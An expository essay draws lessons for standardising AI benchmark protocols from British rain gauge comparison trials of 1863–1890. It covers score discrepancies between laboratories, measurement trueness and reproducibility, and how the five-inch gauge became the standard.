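# Standardising AI evaluations by side-by-side trial: what Symons and Ward's rain gauge experiments can teach

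## What is a side-by-side trial, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A side-by-side trial uses several instruments or procedures to measure the same thing under the same conditions, so that differences in the readings come from the instruments or procedures themselves. British volunteers ran such a trial on rain gauges from 1863 until 1890, and its results shaped the country's standard gauge. People who test AI now face a similar problem, because the same test can give different scores when different people run it.

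*A Short History of the British Rainfall Organization* (Pedgley, 2002) traces the rainfall work to a disagreement in 1859. A run of dry years in the mid-1850s had made people in Britain fear that rainfall had permanently declined. The Marquess of Tweeddale, president of the Scottish Meteorological Society, offered £20 for the best essay on whether western Europe, and Scotland in particular, now had less rain than before. Thomas Jamieson won with an essay that found neither increase nor decrease in the average of 22 stations. The meteorologist James Glaisher, using only the Greenwich record, had already told the public the opposite. He wrote in an official return for June 1859 that the annual fall since 1815 was "becoming smaller", and that wet years were unlikely to make up the loss.

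One place can become drier while the country as a whole does not, so the obvious remedy was to use more stations. George James Symons, a young member of the British Meteorological Society, began collecting every rainfall record he could find, at first in the evenings and on holidays from his job as a government clerk. By 1863 he had tabulated monthly rainfall from 900 stations, with the earliest records dating from 1677. At the end of that year he left his job to work on rainfall unpaid.

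The nine hundred records were hard to compare because the gauges differed in size, shape and height above the ground. Meteorologists had long known that a gauge catches less rain the higher it stands. If an observer moves a gauge from the lawn to the roof, the yearly total drops and the climate appears to have become drier. If observers in one county place their gauges higher than those in the next, the map may show a difference in rainfall that comes only from the placement. A gauge with a steady error can still show a trend at its own site if nobody moves or alters it, because the error is the same every year. Symons made roughly this distinction about his oldest records, which he thought could show long-term variation but not establish averages.

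Observers also disagreed about what counted as a wet day. Some called a day rainy if 0.01 inch fell, some if the stones were wet, and some only if rain stopped outdoor work for six to eight hours. Alexander Buchan, secretary of the Scottish society, admitted to Symons in 1863 that the society had no model gauge to recommend, because it lacked "experiments to determine the best gauge and its proper height".

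Symons returned to the question of 1859. By 1870 he had worked out how English rainfall had varied since 1725, and found that the dry years 1854–8 were unimportant beside those of 1800–09 and especially 1738–50. Long records from many places corrected Glaisher's inference, but they could not show how much rain a given gauge missed, or whether two stations with different gauges really had different rainfall.

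### Two scores for one model

Two organisations can also get different scores for the same AI model on a test of the same name. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the model's score as 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, ran the model on a test of the same name and reported 74% (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more precise figure of 73.6%, give or take 2.8 points. The 7-point gap between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's is two and a half times that margin.

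On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two laboratories scored the model at 90.1% and 90.4%. CAISI reran this test partly to check that its copy of the model was working properly. The close scores make a faulty copy an unlikely explanation for the 7-point gap, though the test could miss a fault that appears only in long tasks. CAISI says its lower software scores were likely due to differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget.

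A difference of seven points is enough to change a conclusion. In DeepSeek's table, its model trails Claude Opus 4.6, from the American developer Anthropic, by 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. In CAISI's table it trails by five. A reader asking whether an open Chinese model had caught up with Opus 4.6 at software repair would conclude that it had from DeepSeek's table, but not from CAISI's.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

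An AI evaluation is a set of tasks, a procedure for running a model on them and a rule for scoring the results. Tests with the same name usually use the same tasks, but whoever runs the test decides much of the procedure and scoring.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions with four possible answers each. In SWE-bench Verified, each task gives the model a software project and a written report of a problem in it, and the model has to change the code to fix it. Even the task list can vary. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that CAISI's version has 489 tasks, while OpenAI ran only 477 of the original 500 for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

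The prompt is the text that gives the model its task. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found a different prompt wording in each. Two of the four include an instruction to think step by step. Whoever runs the test also chooses the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The programs' default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

A multiple-choice question needs little more than that, but in software repair the model has to open files, run commands and look at the results. It does this through a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. DeepSeek used its own framework, with one tool for typing commands and another for editing files, and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a ready-made agent from the evaluation toolkit Inspect and limited each task to a weighted total of 500,000 tokens,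 the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

A model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so a laboratory must also decide how many tries to allow and how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one try. With one try per task, its average score is 30%. If at least one success in eight independent tries counts as a pass, its average score is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Both figures are correct, but they shouldn't be compared on the same chart because they use different scoring rules.

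The last part is the grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an answer passes. On GPQA-Diamond, a short program usually extracts the chosen letter from the reply. SWE-bench Verified runs software tests on the altered code. Some evaluations use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of that model can change the score.

The protocol is the written instructions that fix all of this. If two laboratories share a task list but follow different protocols, they are in effect running two different evaluations under the same name.

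Such disagreements are common when more than one organisation reports a score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 51.9% of cases. The gap can be much wider than DeepSeek's. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on a training method, notes that the open model GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on the Multi-challenge test in a report by the chip maker NVIDIA and 45.34 on the test owner's leaderboard.

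Developers nonetheless compare such numbers. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open models and found that developers had rerun the rival models under one setup in only 8 of them. When developers take a rival's score from another source, readers cannot tell whether the higher score comes from a better model or a more generous protocol.

### Agreement and truth

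Getting the laboratories' numbers to agree would not be enough, because the numbers could agree and still be wrong. ISO's international standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines three terms that make this distinction clear. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the same measurement within a short time, using the same equipment and operator. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories make the same measurement. Trueness is how close the average result is to the real value.

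In an invented example, exactly 10.0 mm of rain reaches the ground in each of three showers, and three observers in one field record it with gauges of the same design.

| Observer | Shower 1 (mm) | Shower 2 (mm) | Shower 3 (mm) | Average (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| B | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| C | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 |

Each observer's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, which measures repeatability. Adding the scatter between observers raises the figure to about 0.13 mm, which measures reproducibility. The gauges are excellent by either measure. But their readings average 9.1 mm, so the design misses 9% of the rain, and the three observers could not discover this by comparing their readings with one another.

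A little algebra shows why. With the quantities that ISO defines, any single reading can be written as

y = μ + δ + B + e

where μ is the true value, δ is the bias of the method, B is the extra bias of one laboratory and e is random error. When two laboratories using the same method compare their readings of the same thing, they subtract one y from the other. The terms μ and δ are in both readings and cancel. What remains is the difference between the two laboratories' own biases, plus noise. An error that every laboratory shares leaves no trace in the comparison, however large it is.

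Finding δ requires a reference value from outside the method. ISO allows several sources for this value, including scientific theory, certification by a recognised body, and consensus reached through collaborative experiment. If the laboratories that form the consensus all use the same flawed gauge, the reference value will include the gauge's error, and comparing the gauge with it won't reveal the flaw. The close match between DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores on GPQA-Diamond could hide a shared error in the same way, because both scores would be high and would still agree if the model's training data had included the questions.

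ISO's definition of reproducibility assumes that every laboratory uses the same method, but DeepSeek and CAISI used different methods on SWE-bench Verified. The 7-point gap between their scores therefore does not measure the test's reproducibility, because it combines any difference that would remain if both followed one protocol with any difference caused by their protocols.

### Hold the rain fixed and change the gauge

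A side-by-side trial separates such mixtures by the same subtraction, using instruments that differ on purpose. Two gauges stand on one lawn, close enough to receive the same rain, and are alike in everything except, say, the width of the funnel. The true rainfall μ, though unknown, cancels again. The biases do not cancel, because the designs differ, and over enough showers to average out the noise, the remaining difference is the effect of width. The experimenter then restores the width, changes the height and repeats the trial. Finding no difference is useful too, because observers can then choose the cheaper or handier gauge without affecting the record.

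Changing width and height together would still show which complete gauge caught more, but not why. Türkoğlu draws this distinction for claims about model design. Of 73 claims that a new component was an improvement, 19 came with a comparison that changed only that component, 20 with one that also changed other things, and 34 with no comparison. The published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified are like the group of 20, since both the scaffold and the working budget differed. To find out what caused the 7-point difference, someone would have to take DeepSeek's setup and change one part at a time until it matched CAISI's. Even that assumes the parts act separately, but a larger budget could matter a great deal in one scaffold and hardly at all in another.

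In an AI trial, a reference model with fixed weights, tested by every laboratory, takes the place of the rain. Anthropic has done something similar within one company. Its engineers ran the same Claude model through the same scaffold and the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, and changed only the limits on each task's computing resources. As they loosened the limits over six settings, from strict to none, the share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and success rates rose. Because nothing else had changed, the engineers could attribute the rise to the resource limits.

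That experiment involved one laboratory and one feature of the setup. A shared evaluation would have to work for many laboratories. This applies both to capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do, and to safety evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. When Symons and his volunteers began their trial, hundreds of gauges of different designs were already in use and their records had been published. Could AI laboratories do better by using a staged side-by-side trial to settle the protocol of a shared evaluation before anyone adopts it as a standard?

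## What did Symons and Ward compare, and what did they find?

Symons began his first gauge trial in 1858, five years before the work at Calne. It was a small comparison of gauges of different sizes and shapes in his own garden, made with a good deal of encouragement from his mother, according to Pedgley. *On the Results obtained with different forms of Rain-Gauges*, a paper in the proceedings of the Royal Society of Edinburgh for 1840–41, had already set out a plan to measure the effects of a gauge's height and funnel size. It also proposed trying a spherical gauge and a tilted funnel that always turned towards the wind. The work evidently did not settle the choice of gauge in Scotland, where Buchan still had no model gauge to recommend in 1863.

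Buchan had admitted this when Symons asked him for a gauge recommended by the Scottish society. Symons wanted it for a bigger set of experiments, including tests of height, which Michael Foster Ward, a colonel who lived at Castle House in Calne, Wiltshire, had offered to run. Buchan promised Symons two types. Some of the gauges on Ward's lawn therefore formed a series graded by width or by height, while others were complete designs that differed from one another in several ways at once. Symons published a plan of the lawn showing each gauge's position, together with its total for 1865, in *British Rainfall*, his annual volume of records.

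### Eight sites in 27 years

Throughout the experiments, volunteers also worked at sites other than Calne. Salter (1921) lists them and the dates of their work in *The Rainfall of the British Isles*. Salter ran the British Rainfall Organization, the network Symons had founded.

| Site | Observer | Dates | Purpose or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calne, Wiltshire | Colonel M. F. Ward | from 1863 | Width, height and pattern, on a lawn |
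| Castleton Moor, near Manchester | Rev. J. Chadwick Bates | from 1863 | A parallel series |
| Rotherham, Yorkshire | R. Chrimes | 1865–72 | A large collection on the flat roof of a reservoir |
| Hurst Green, Sussex | Rev. T. E. Crallan | from 1866 | Materials |
| Stratfield Turgis, Hampshire | Rev. C. H. Griffith | from about 1867 | The Sussex and Calne gauges, and others from Symons |
| Aldershot, Hampshire | Sergeant Arnold | from 1869 | A separate series |
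| Hawsker, near Whitby | Rev. F. W. Stow | from 1870 | The Stratfield Turgis gauges in a windier climate |
| Ulley Reservoir, Yorkshire | Rotherham Corporation | 1875–90 | The Rotherham gauges, on a reservoir bank |

Some of the moves were accidents of the volunteers' lives. Ward left Calne for Switzerland, as Naylor (2018), in *Thermometer screens and the geographies of uniformity in nineteenth-century meteorology*, records, and Crallan passed on his set after about a year. Griffith, a clergyman and keen microscopist, took both sets into his rectory garden. (Naylor places Crallan at Framfield, also in Sussex, where Salter has Hurst Green.)

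Salter explains that the move to Hawsker was meant to let Stow repeat the readings in the more exposed climate of the north. If one gauge catches 5% less than another in a sheltered Hampshire garden, and again 5% less near the Yorkshire coast, the gauges themselves probably cause the difference. If the gap doubles at the coast, the site must contribute. Salter thought this precaution had proved very important, though the Hawsker and Ulley readings were more useful for deciding where to put a gauge than which pattern to buy.

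The Calne gauges probably moved at the end of 1867, the year Pedgley gives. Salter's wording could also mean four years after Griffith began, or about 1871. That cannot be right, because the Stratfield Turgis gauges went to Hawsker in 1870, and *British Rainfall* for 1868 already carried a picture of the Calne gauges in Griffith's garden. The lengths of the records also fit 1867. A series of four and a half years from the middle of 1863 would finish at the end of 1867, and a two-year series at Stratfield Turgis would cover 1868 and 1869.

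### Wide and narrow gauges

The size results survive in Kurtyka's *Precipitation Measurements Study* (1953), a review written for the US Army's Signal Corps. Kurtyka took them from an 1885 publication by Heinrich Wild, who ran his own gauge experiments in Russia. The figures give the depth of rain each gauge caught as a percentage of the depth caught by the 12-inch gauge at the same site. Because they compare depths, a wide gauge does not get a higher percentage merely because it collects more water.

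| Diameter (inches) | Calne, 4½ years | Stratfield Turgis, 2 years | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.4 | 91.6 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 95.6 | 97.8 | +2.2 |
| 4 | 99.7 | 100.2 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 97.8 | −1.8 |
| 6 | 102.6 | 100.9 | −1.7 |
| 8 | 103.6 | 99.1 | −4.5 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 24 | 100.0 | 101.3 | +1.3 |

The one-inch gauge fell short by 8.6% at Calne and 8.4% at Stratfield Turgis. These deficits are almost the same despite different observers and different years, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two-inch gauge also fell short at both sites, by 4.4% and 2.2%.

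From four inches upwards there is no such regularity. At Calne the catch rises to 103.6 at eight inches and then drops back to 100. At Stratfield Turgis the eight-inch gauge caught slightly less than the 12-inch. Its relative catch differed by 4.5 points between the two sites, which is more than the whole spread among gauges of four inches or more at either site (4.0 points at Calne and 3.5 at Stratfield Turgis). Kurtyka concludes that gauges above four inches agree within 1 or 2 per cent, but that seems to me too generous a reading of these figures, since two of the Calne gauges are further out than that.

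Comparing the two sites gives a rough estimate of the noise in the figures. For the five gauges of four inches or more, excluding the 12-inch, which is 100 by definition, the root mean square change between sites is 2.4 points. Each change is the difference between two uncertain figures, so dividing by √2 gives an error of about 1.7 points for a single figure, or 1.2 for the average of the two sites. This estimate is crude, because it rests on five numbers and counts any real effect of the site as noise. Even so, the one-inch gauge's average deficit of 8.5 points is clearly real, the two-inch gauge's 3.3 points is fairly convincing, and the five-inch gauge's 1.3 points could easily be noise.

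Symons made a bolder claim in 1867, that a five-inch gauge recorded the same as one 20 times the size. He was replying to a critic in the *Mechanics Magazine* who had complained that he favoured small gauges. He had good grounds, because at Calne a five-inch gauge differed by only 0.4 points from a 24-inch gauge, which has 23 times the mouth area. At Stratfield Turgis, after he made the claim, the gap was 3.5 points.

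Kurtyka reports two usual explanations for why a very narrow gauge loses rain, which are that small amounts are hard to measure and that water clings to the gauge's surfaces. A hundredth of an inch of rain is only 0.13 millilitres, or two or three drops, on a one-inch mouth, compared with 18.5 millilitres on a 12-inch mouth. If three drops of 0.05 millilitres each stay behind in each gauge on each of 200 wet days, the one-inch gauge loses 2.3 inches in the year, about 8% of the total in a place with 30 inches of rain, while the 12-inch gauge loses almost nothing.

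If that is the cause, narrow gauges should do better when observers handle the water more carefully, and later trials suggest that they can. In Philadelphia, a two-inch and a 24-inch gauge agreed within 1% over three years. At the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, gauges only three-quarters of an inch wide caught more than large ones. Kurtyka's colleagues in Illinois found the reverse in the summer of 1952, when two three-quarter-inch gauges averaged nearly 3% less than two eight-inch gauges. The deficit at Calne and Stratfield Turgis was real, but it probably came from measuring tiny quantities of water, not from rain failing to enter a narrow mouth.

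### Height and the wind

The effect of height on rain gauge readings had puzzled people for much longer. In 1769 the physician William Heberden published measurements from three gauges. The one in a garden, a foot above the ground, collected 22.61 inches, one on a housetop at 30 feet collected 18.14, and one on an abbey tower at 151 feet collected 12.10, little more than half the garden's figure.

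One explanation was that raindrops grow as they fall. Benjamin Franklin suggested that a cold drop might gather moisture from the air as a cold bottle gathers dew, so a gauge near the ground would catch bigger drops. He did not think the evidence was conclusive, but the idea became generally accepted and lasted into the next century.

Alexander Dallas Bache tested the rival explanation, wind, in Philadelphia in 1838. He put four gauges at the corners of a square tower, all 162 feet above the ground. Although the gauges were at the same height, the sheltered corners caught about one and a half times as much rain as the windward ones on average, and sometimes 2.3 times as much. Bache then raised gauges on poles six feet above the parapet. In the same test, the ratio between corners was 1.68 at the parapet but 1.08 on the poles. Wind striking the tower could explain why six feet of extra height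 almost removed the difference, but growing raindrops could not.

A rain gauge disturbs the wind as the tower did, but on a smaller scale. William Stanley Jevons, later better known as an economist, set out this argument with diagrams in 1861. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Jevons effect* entry describes a disturbance in the airflow that carries some of the rain past the gauge instead of into it. The loss depends on the wind speed and the gauge's height.

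Slanting rain is not enough to cause a loss. Suppose that each cubic metre of air holds n drops, all falling at speed v. The number entering a level mouth of area A each second is

n × v × A

and the wind speed does not appear in it. A steady wind carries some drops away from the mouth, but it brings in just as many from the other side. The loss arises because the gauge is an obstacle. Air has to rise over it and speeds up as it crosses the mouth, so drops that were about to fall in travel over the far rim. Eddies inside the funnel can also lift out drops that have already entered.

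Wind affects small drops most because they fall slowly. Kurtyka gives fall speeds of 2.3 metres per second for a drop half a millimetre wide and 8.9 for one four millimetres wide. If the air above the windward rim rose at half a metre per second (an invented figure), it would slow the small drop by more than a fifth and the large drop by about 6%.

Bornstein's measurements fit this account fairly well. He compared an unprotected gauge with one inside a Nipher shield, a cone-shaped collar that steadies the air around the mouth. In heavy rain the unprotected gauge caught 6% less in winds of 1 to 3 miles an hour and 17% less in winds of 13 to 18. In fine rain the deficits were 25% and 52%. But the 52% figure comes from only two days, and four days of fine rain with almost no wind still showed a deficit of 23%, which wind can hardly explain.

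By 1881 Symons had results from many experimenters. He expressed the average catch at each height as a percentage of the catch at one foot. The last column in the table below shows what the percentages would be if every doubling of the height lowered the catch by two percentage points.

| Height of rim | Catch (1 foot = 100) | Two points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inches | 105 | 105.2 |
| 4 inches | 103 | 103.2 |
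| 6 inches | 102 | 102.0 |
| 8 inches | 101 | 101.2 |
| 1 foot | 100 | 100.0 |
| 1.5 feet | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 2.5 feet | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| 5 feet | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| 20 feet | 90.0 | 91.4 |

The simple rule stays within a point and a half of Symons's averages at every height. Wind over open ground also tends to strengthen by roughly equal amounts each time the height doubles, so this is about the pattern one would expect if wind caused the loss. In practice, a few inches matter a great deal near the ground but very little higher up. A gauge loses as much rain when its rim is raised from two inches to one foot as when it is raised from five feet to twenty.

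Heberden's housetop gauge lost twice as much as Symons's average at 20 feet, presumably because a house disturbs the wind far more than a gauge does. Symons found that a gauge in the middle of a large flat roof agreed within 2% with one near the ground, and that the differences were larger in more open places. His percentages are therefore averages over particular sites, and nobody could safely use them to correct a gauge elsewhere. Wild found a much steeper loss with height in Russia, which he attributed to more frequent snow.

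Rain that hits the lawn can bounce into a low gauge, and the experiments suggested that this splashing was significant when the rim was less than a foot high. The two-inch gauge's extra 5% could therefore have come partly from losing less rain to the wind, which made its reading more accurate, and partly from splashes, which made it less accurate. Comparing rims at different heights above the same grass cannot separate the two effects. The later British standard's one-foot rim was a compromise. It was meant to prevent in-splashing, according to the Science Museum Group's *Standard five-inch rain gauge* page, but it left some of what hydrologists now call undercatch, which Muchan and Dixon (2019), in *Insights into rainfall undercatch for differing raingauge rim heights*, define as the difference between the rain caught and the rain reaching ground level.

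### Shape and material

Because wind and splashing both affect the catch, the gauge that catches the most is not always the best. Kurtyka remarks that many investigators did judge gauges by how much they caught, on the ground that nearly all errors are losses. But a funnel whose mouth leans at 45 degrees into a wind that blows as fast as the drops fall catches 41% more than a level mouth of the same area, even if the gauge does not disturb the air. None of that extra rain would have fallen on an equal area of level ground. Kurtyka includes a picture of a rotating 45-degree gauge used in England in 1870 by someone named Arnold, presumably the sergeant at Aldershot. Such a gauge is useful for studying the slant of rain, but its total does not measure the rainfall on level ground.

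Leaks can also raise a reading. In Luke Howard's gauge, a metal collar joined the funnel to the neck of a bottle. Repeated removal loosened the collar, especially in frost, and water running down the outside of the funnel then got in. James Glaisher's gauge had a similar weakness, although Salter otherwise considered it a very good design.

Hugh Robert Mill, a later director of the rainfall organization, measured how large this error could become. For six years, observers kept several Glaisher gauges that inspectors had condemned beside new five-inch Snowdon gauges. One faulty gauge read 32.6 inches in 1901 against the Snowdon's 30.9. In 1904 it read 41.6 against 28.3, an excess of 47%. Two sound Glaisher gauges stayed within about 3% of the Snowdon gauges beside them throughout. The large error therefore came from wear, and a one-season trial with new gauges would not have shown it.

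Salter thought the most common fault of early patterns was a shallow funnel. Some were also too small to hold a heavy fall or to be sunk into the ground, which exposed the collected water to heat and frost. One of these, the "British Association" gauge, was also called the Symons gauge, though Symons had discarded it early in his investigations. The trials as a whole led him and his successors to the Snowdon pattern, which has a deep, straight-sided rim above its funnel.

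The funnel's material made less difference. Crallan and Griffith found that ebonite, a hard rubber, was as good as copper or slightly better, but the improvement was too small to justify the extra cost. Griffith also found that old paint swells and soaks up water like a blotter, which is a reason not to paint a funnel.

Later measurements suggest how much a gauge's material and colour could affect its readings. A film of water stays on the metal after every shower and then evaporates. One researcher put the loss at 0.004 inch per wetting for the British eight-inch copper gauge and 0.012 inch for a German gauge of galvanised iron, and attributed the difference to the smoother copper. Over 100 wettings, the losses would total 0.4 inch and 1.2 inches, or 1.3% and 4% of a year's rainfall of 30 inches. However, the two gauges also differed in width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect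 of the material. White gauges read about 1% higher than black ones.

### Weak points in the design

Salter called the long Rotherham and Ulley record one of the most conclusive pieces of deliberate research ever done on measuring rain. The praise seems fair for height and exposure, because different people had found the same effect at many places and had a physical explanation for it. The evidence on width is weaker, and a modern experimenter would object first to the lack of replication.

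The size table has one figure for each width at each site, which suggests that each site had only one gauge of each width. If so, any peculiarity of that gauge would look like an effect of its width. The Illinois trial of 1952 shows how much gauges of the same width can differ. It had 25 gauges about six feet apart, at roughly the same level. Two eight-inch gauges of the same type caught 9.39 and 9.49 inches over the summer, a difference of 1%. Two of the three-quarter-inch gauges differed by 2%. Several of the differences between the larger gauges at Calne and Stratfield Turgis are no bigger than that.

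Victorian rain gauges also had manufacturing errors. The British Association's *On the Rainfall of the British Isles* (1874) includes an inspector's measurements of two gauges that stood close together in a York garden. Both were nominally five inches wide, but their average diameters were 4.983 and 5.035 inches, so the wider one had 2% more area and would collect 2% more water from the same shower. When the measuring glass showed half an inch, the reading was also too high, by 0.012 inch for one gauge and 0.023 inch for the other. These gauges belonged to a private observer, and Symons presumably took more care over the trial set, but a maker could easily produce gauges that differed by one or two per cent.

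The measuring glass matters because each width of gauge needs its own scale. A pint of water means a much greater depth of rain in a five-inch gauge than in a 12-inch one. A badly marked glass would therefore look like an effect of the gauge's size. Salter calculated that an error of 0.005 inch in every daily reading adds up to about an inch in a year. In a place with 30 inches of rain a year, that is more than 3%, about the same as the eight-inch gauge's excess at Calne.

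Position on the lawn is another possible cause. A gauge beside a shrub or downwind of a larger gauge may catch less than one in the open, whatever its width. Symons wrote in *British Rainfall 1867* that the tops of surrounding objects, such as trees and houses, should never be more than 30 degrees above the gauge, so a 20-foot tree had to be at least 35 feet away. His rule excluded the worst sites but did not make every spot on a lawn equal. Drawing lots for the positions and swapping the gauges from time to time would have stopped a good or bad spot from affecting the same width for years.

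The eight-inch gauge shows how hard it is to separate these causes afterwards. Ward's whole set went to Stratfield Turgis, so the same eight-inch gauge may have stood at both sites. If it did, a fault in its diameter would have been present at both and could not explain the shift of 4.5 points. The remaining possible causes are its place on the lawn, the wind at each site, damage on the journey, a different measuring glass or reader, and the weather of different years. Because all of these changed together when the gauges moved, the move was a good test of whether a result would hold elsewhere, but it could not show why a result had changed.

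The results also depend on which gauge is the reference. Setting the 24-inch gauge to 100 instead of the 12-inch doesn't change the Calne figures, because the two gauges tied there. At Stratfield Turgis, the eight-inch gauge falls from 99.1 to 97.8 and the five-inch gauge falls to 96.5. The eight-inch gauge's shift between sites therefore grows from 4.5 points to 5.8. The trial doesn't show which of the two large gauges was more accurate.

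The same difficulty arose with thermometers in the same rectory garden. From November 1868 to April 1870, in another trial that Symons organised, Griffith compared nine designs of stand for shading thermometers. He read the dry and wet thermometers three times a day. Naylor quotes Frederic Gaster of the Meteorological Office, who wrote the report, as admitting that "we do not know even now how far from truth" the readings on any stand were. Gaster could say only how far they differed from a standard that was thought to be somewhat faulty.

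A better reference would have needed a different kind of instrument, but the doubts about width were easier to resolve. Ward could have added eight gauges, a second for each width in the table, and swapped the gauges' positions halfway through. This would have separated the effect of width from the quirks of a single gauge or patch of grass.

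## How did the five-inch gauge become the British standard?

The trials settled only part of the standard. They ruled out very narrow funnels and gave Symons a reason to fix the height of the rim, but they showed no dependable difference among gauges four inches wide or more. He could therefore choose among those widths for convenience. Most of the other details came from experience with gauges that leaked, froze or overflowed, and observers decided some of the rules by vote.

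### Why five inches?

A small gauge was more convenient. In *The Weather*, an address to the Essex Field Club in May 1888, Symons explained to amateurs how to measure rain. He warned that four inches could fall in a day anywhere in the British Isles, and advised against buying a gauge that held less. Four inches of rain amounts to 1.3 litres in a five-inch gauge, 3.3 litres in an eight-inch gauge and nearly 30 litres in a 24-inch gauge. The observer has to lift all this water out and pour it into a narrow measuring glass. Pedgley records that Symons mocked the critic in the *Mechanics Magazine* by offering his results to "the advocates of washing tubs instead of pipkins" (small cooking pots).

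A five-inch gauge is still wide enough to read easily. It collects 3.2 millilitres from a hundredth of an inch of rain. Salter recommended a measuring glass no more than about 1.5 inches wide inside. The gauge's mouth has 11 times the area of a glass that wide, so that rain stands about a ninth of an inch high in the glass.

These arguments would support a four-inch gauge almost as well. At both Calne and Stratfield Turgis, the four-inch gauge was within 0.3 points of the 12-inch, closer than the five-inch was. The five-inch gauge probably became the standard because it was already an ordinary size. *British Rainfall 1867* records that Symons inspected a five-inch gauge at St Leonards in Sussex in April 1863. The original gauge at Seathwaite, a very wet station in the Lake District, was also five inches wide and was first inspected in 1862, according to *British Rainfall* for 1895. Both gauges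 were in use before Ward had any results. Once a trial has found little difference between two sizes, keeping the familiar one saves people the trouble of changing.

Symons accepted gauges wider than five inches at mountain stations. *British Rainfall 1867* lists four requirements for gauges there: they had to be easy to read, resist frost, catch some snow and be unlikely to go wrong. The London instrument maker Louis Casella built 13 gauges to meet these requirements, each eight inches wide and four feet long, with three feet buried. None of the requirements concerns how accurately the gauge catches rain, which makes sense if Symons already believed that most widths caught it equally well.

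### The Snowdon pattern

By 1888 Symons considered the Snowdon pattern the best gauge for ordinary places, and he recommended it to the Essex Field Club. Each part of the gauge prevents a particular fault.

| Part | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Stiff brass ring with a sharp edge | A bent mouth, which would change the catching area, and a blunt edge, which would split drops unevenly |
| Deep vertical wall above the funnel | Loss of snow, and of drops that splash off the funnel |
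| Bottle with a narrow neck that takes the funnel's pipe | Evaporation of the collected water |
| Inner can around the bottle | Loss of water when more than about three inches of rain overfills the bottle |
| Outer can, partly buried | Heating and freezing of the water, and movement of the gauge in wind |
| Few soldered joints, placed away from daily strain | Leaks, both inwards and outwards |
| Rim about a foot above short grass | Splashes from the ground |

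The pattern's distinctive feature is its deep wall. The Science Museum Group's *Rain gauge designed by Alexander Binnie for use at Bradford waterworks* has the same deep rim, which the museum says makers introduced for gauges on Snowdon, in Wales, because it measured snow better. Casella made the Science Museum Group's *George James Symons designed rain gauge, with bottle, pail and measuring cylinder* for that area in 1871.

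If the rim was new at about that time, no Snowdon gauge could have stood on Ward's lawn, because the Calne trial ended in 1867. Salter still wrote that the several series of experiments pointed "conclusively" to the Snowdon type. The later series may have included one, but the early trials could only have shown the faults of earlier gauges. *British Rainfall* for 1895 credits experience instead, describing the rim of the old Seathwaite gauge as flatter than "experience has proved to be desirable".

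Makers and observers went on changing details without another trial like Ward's. In 1888 Symons's diagram showed four stakes holding the gauge in the ground. By 1921 Salter advised against wooden pegs and preferred a block of cement or a length of buried drainpipe. Casella's firm later hung the inner can from a collar so that the air around it protected the water from heat and frost.

Buyers could also choose the material. Symons told the Essex Field Club that gauges cost from 10s 6d to £1 1s, depending on whether they were made of lacquered tin, galvanised iron or copper. Salter expected a well-kept copper gauge to stay accurate for 50 years and a galvanised one for 30. Durability was therefore a better reason to choose copper than the small differences in catch that Crallan and Griffith had found between materials.

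### Rules that no trial could settle

Two observers with identical gauges could still publish different daily records. Suppose an inch of rain falls on the evening of the 16th and both observers measure it at 9 a.m. on the 17th. If one enters it under the 16th and the other under the 17th, a map of the 16th will show an inch at one station and nothing at the other. The monthly totals will agree unless the rain falls on the last night of the month.

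Glaisher had recommended entering the amount under the day of the reading. Symons preferred the day before, and by 1866 he had persuaded Glaisher and agreed the rule with the observers. It followed the practice of the majority, which Symons determined by what he called "a species of voting". The councils of the British and Scottish meteorological societies then ratified the rule.

A vote was a sensible way to decide because both rules describe the same water, and no comparison of gauges could show that one was true. Symons chose the earlier date because a reading at 9 a.m. on the 17th covers 15 hours of the 16th and only nine of the 17th.

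By the same year observers had agreed to count days with 0.01 inch or more instead of "rainy days", which they had defined in many ways. They still had to use some judgement, because they rounded their readings. Symons's instructions, as the Essex Field Club printed them, were to throw away anything under 0.005 inch and to enter 0.005 to 0.010 as 0.01, so a day counted if the gauge held at least 0.005 inch.

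In a five-inch gauge, 0.005 inch of rain is only 1.6 millilitres, and it stands about a twentieth of an inch high in Salter's measuring glass. Salter found that a flat-bottomed glass made this amount hard to judge, and that a slight personal bias could seriously change the number of rain days. Two stations with the same yearly rainfall could therefore report different numbers of rain days because their glasses had different shapes. The later "Camden" glass tapered at the bottom, which spread out the lowest marks, and had an extra line at 0.005 inch.

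Symons also told observers to include water from dew and fog. He argued that nobody could be sure a small amount was all dew without watching all night, and that observers who visited a gauge once a month could not separate dew from rain. He accepted a slightly impure measurement because everyone could make it in the same way.

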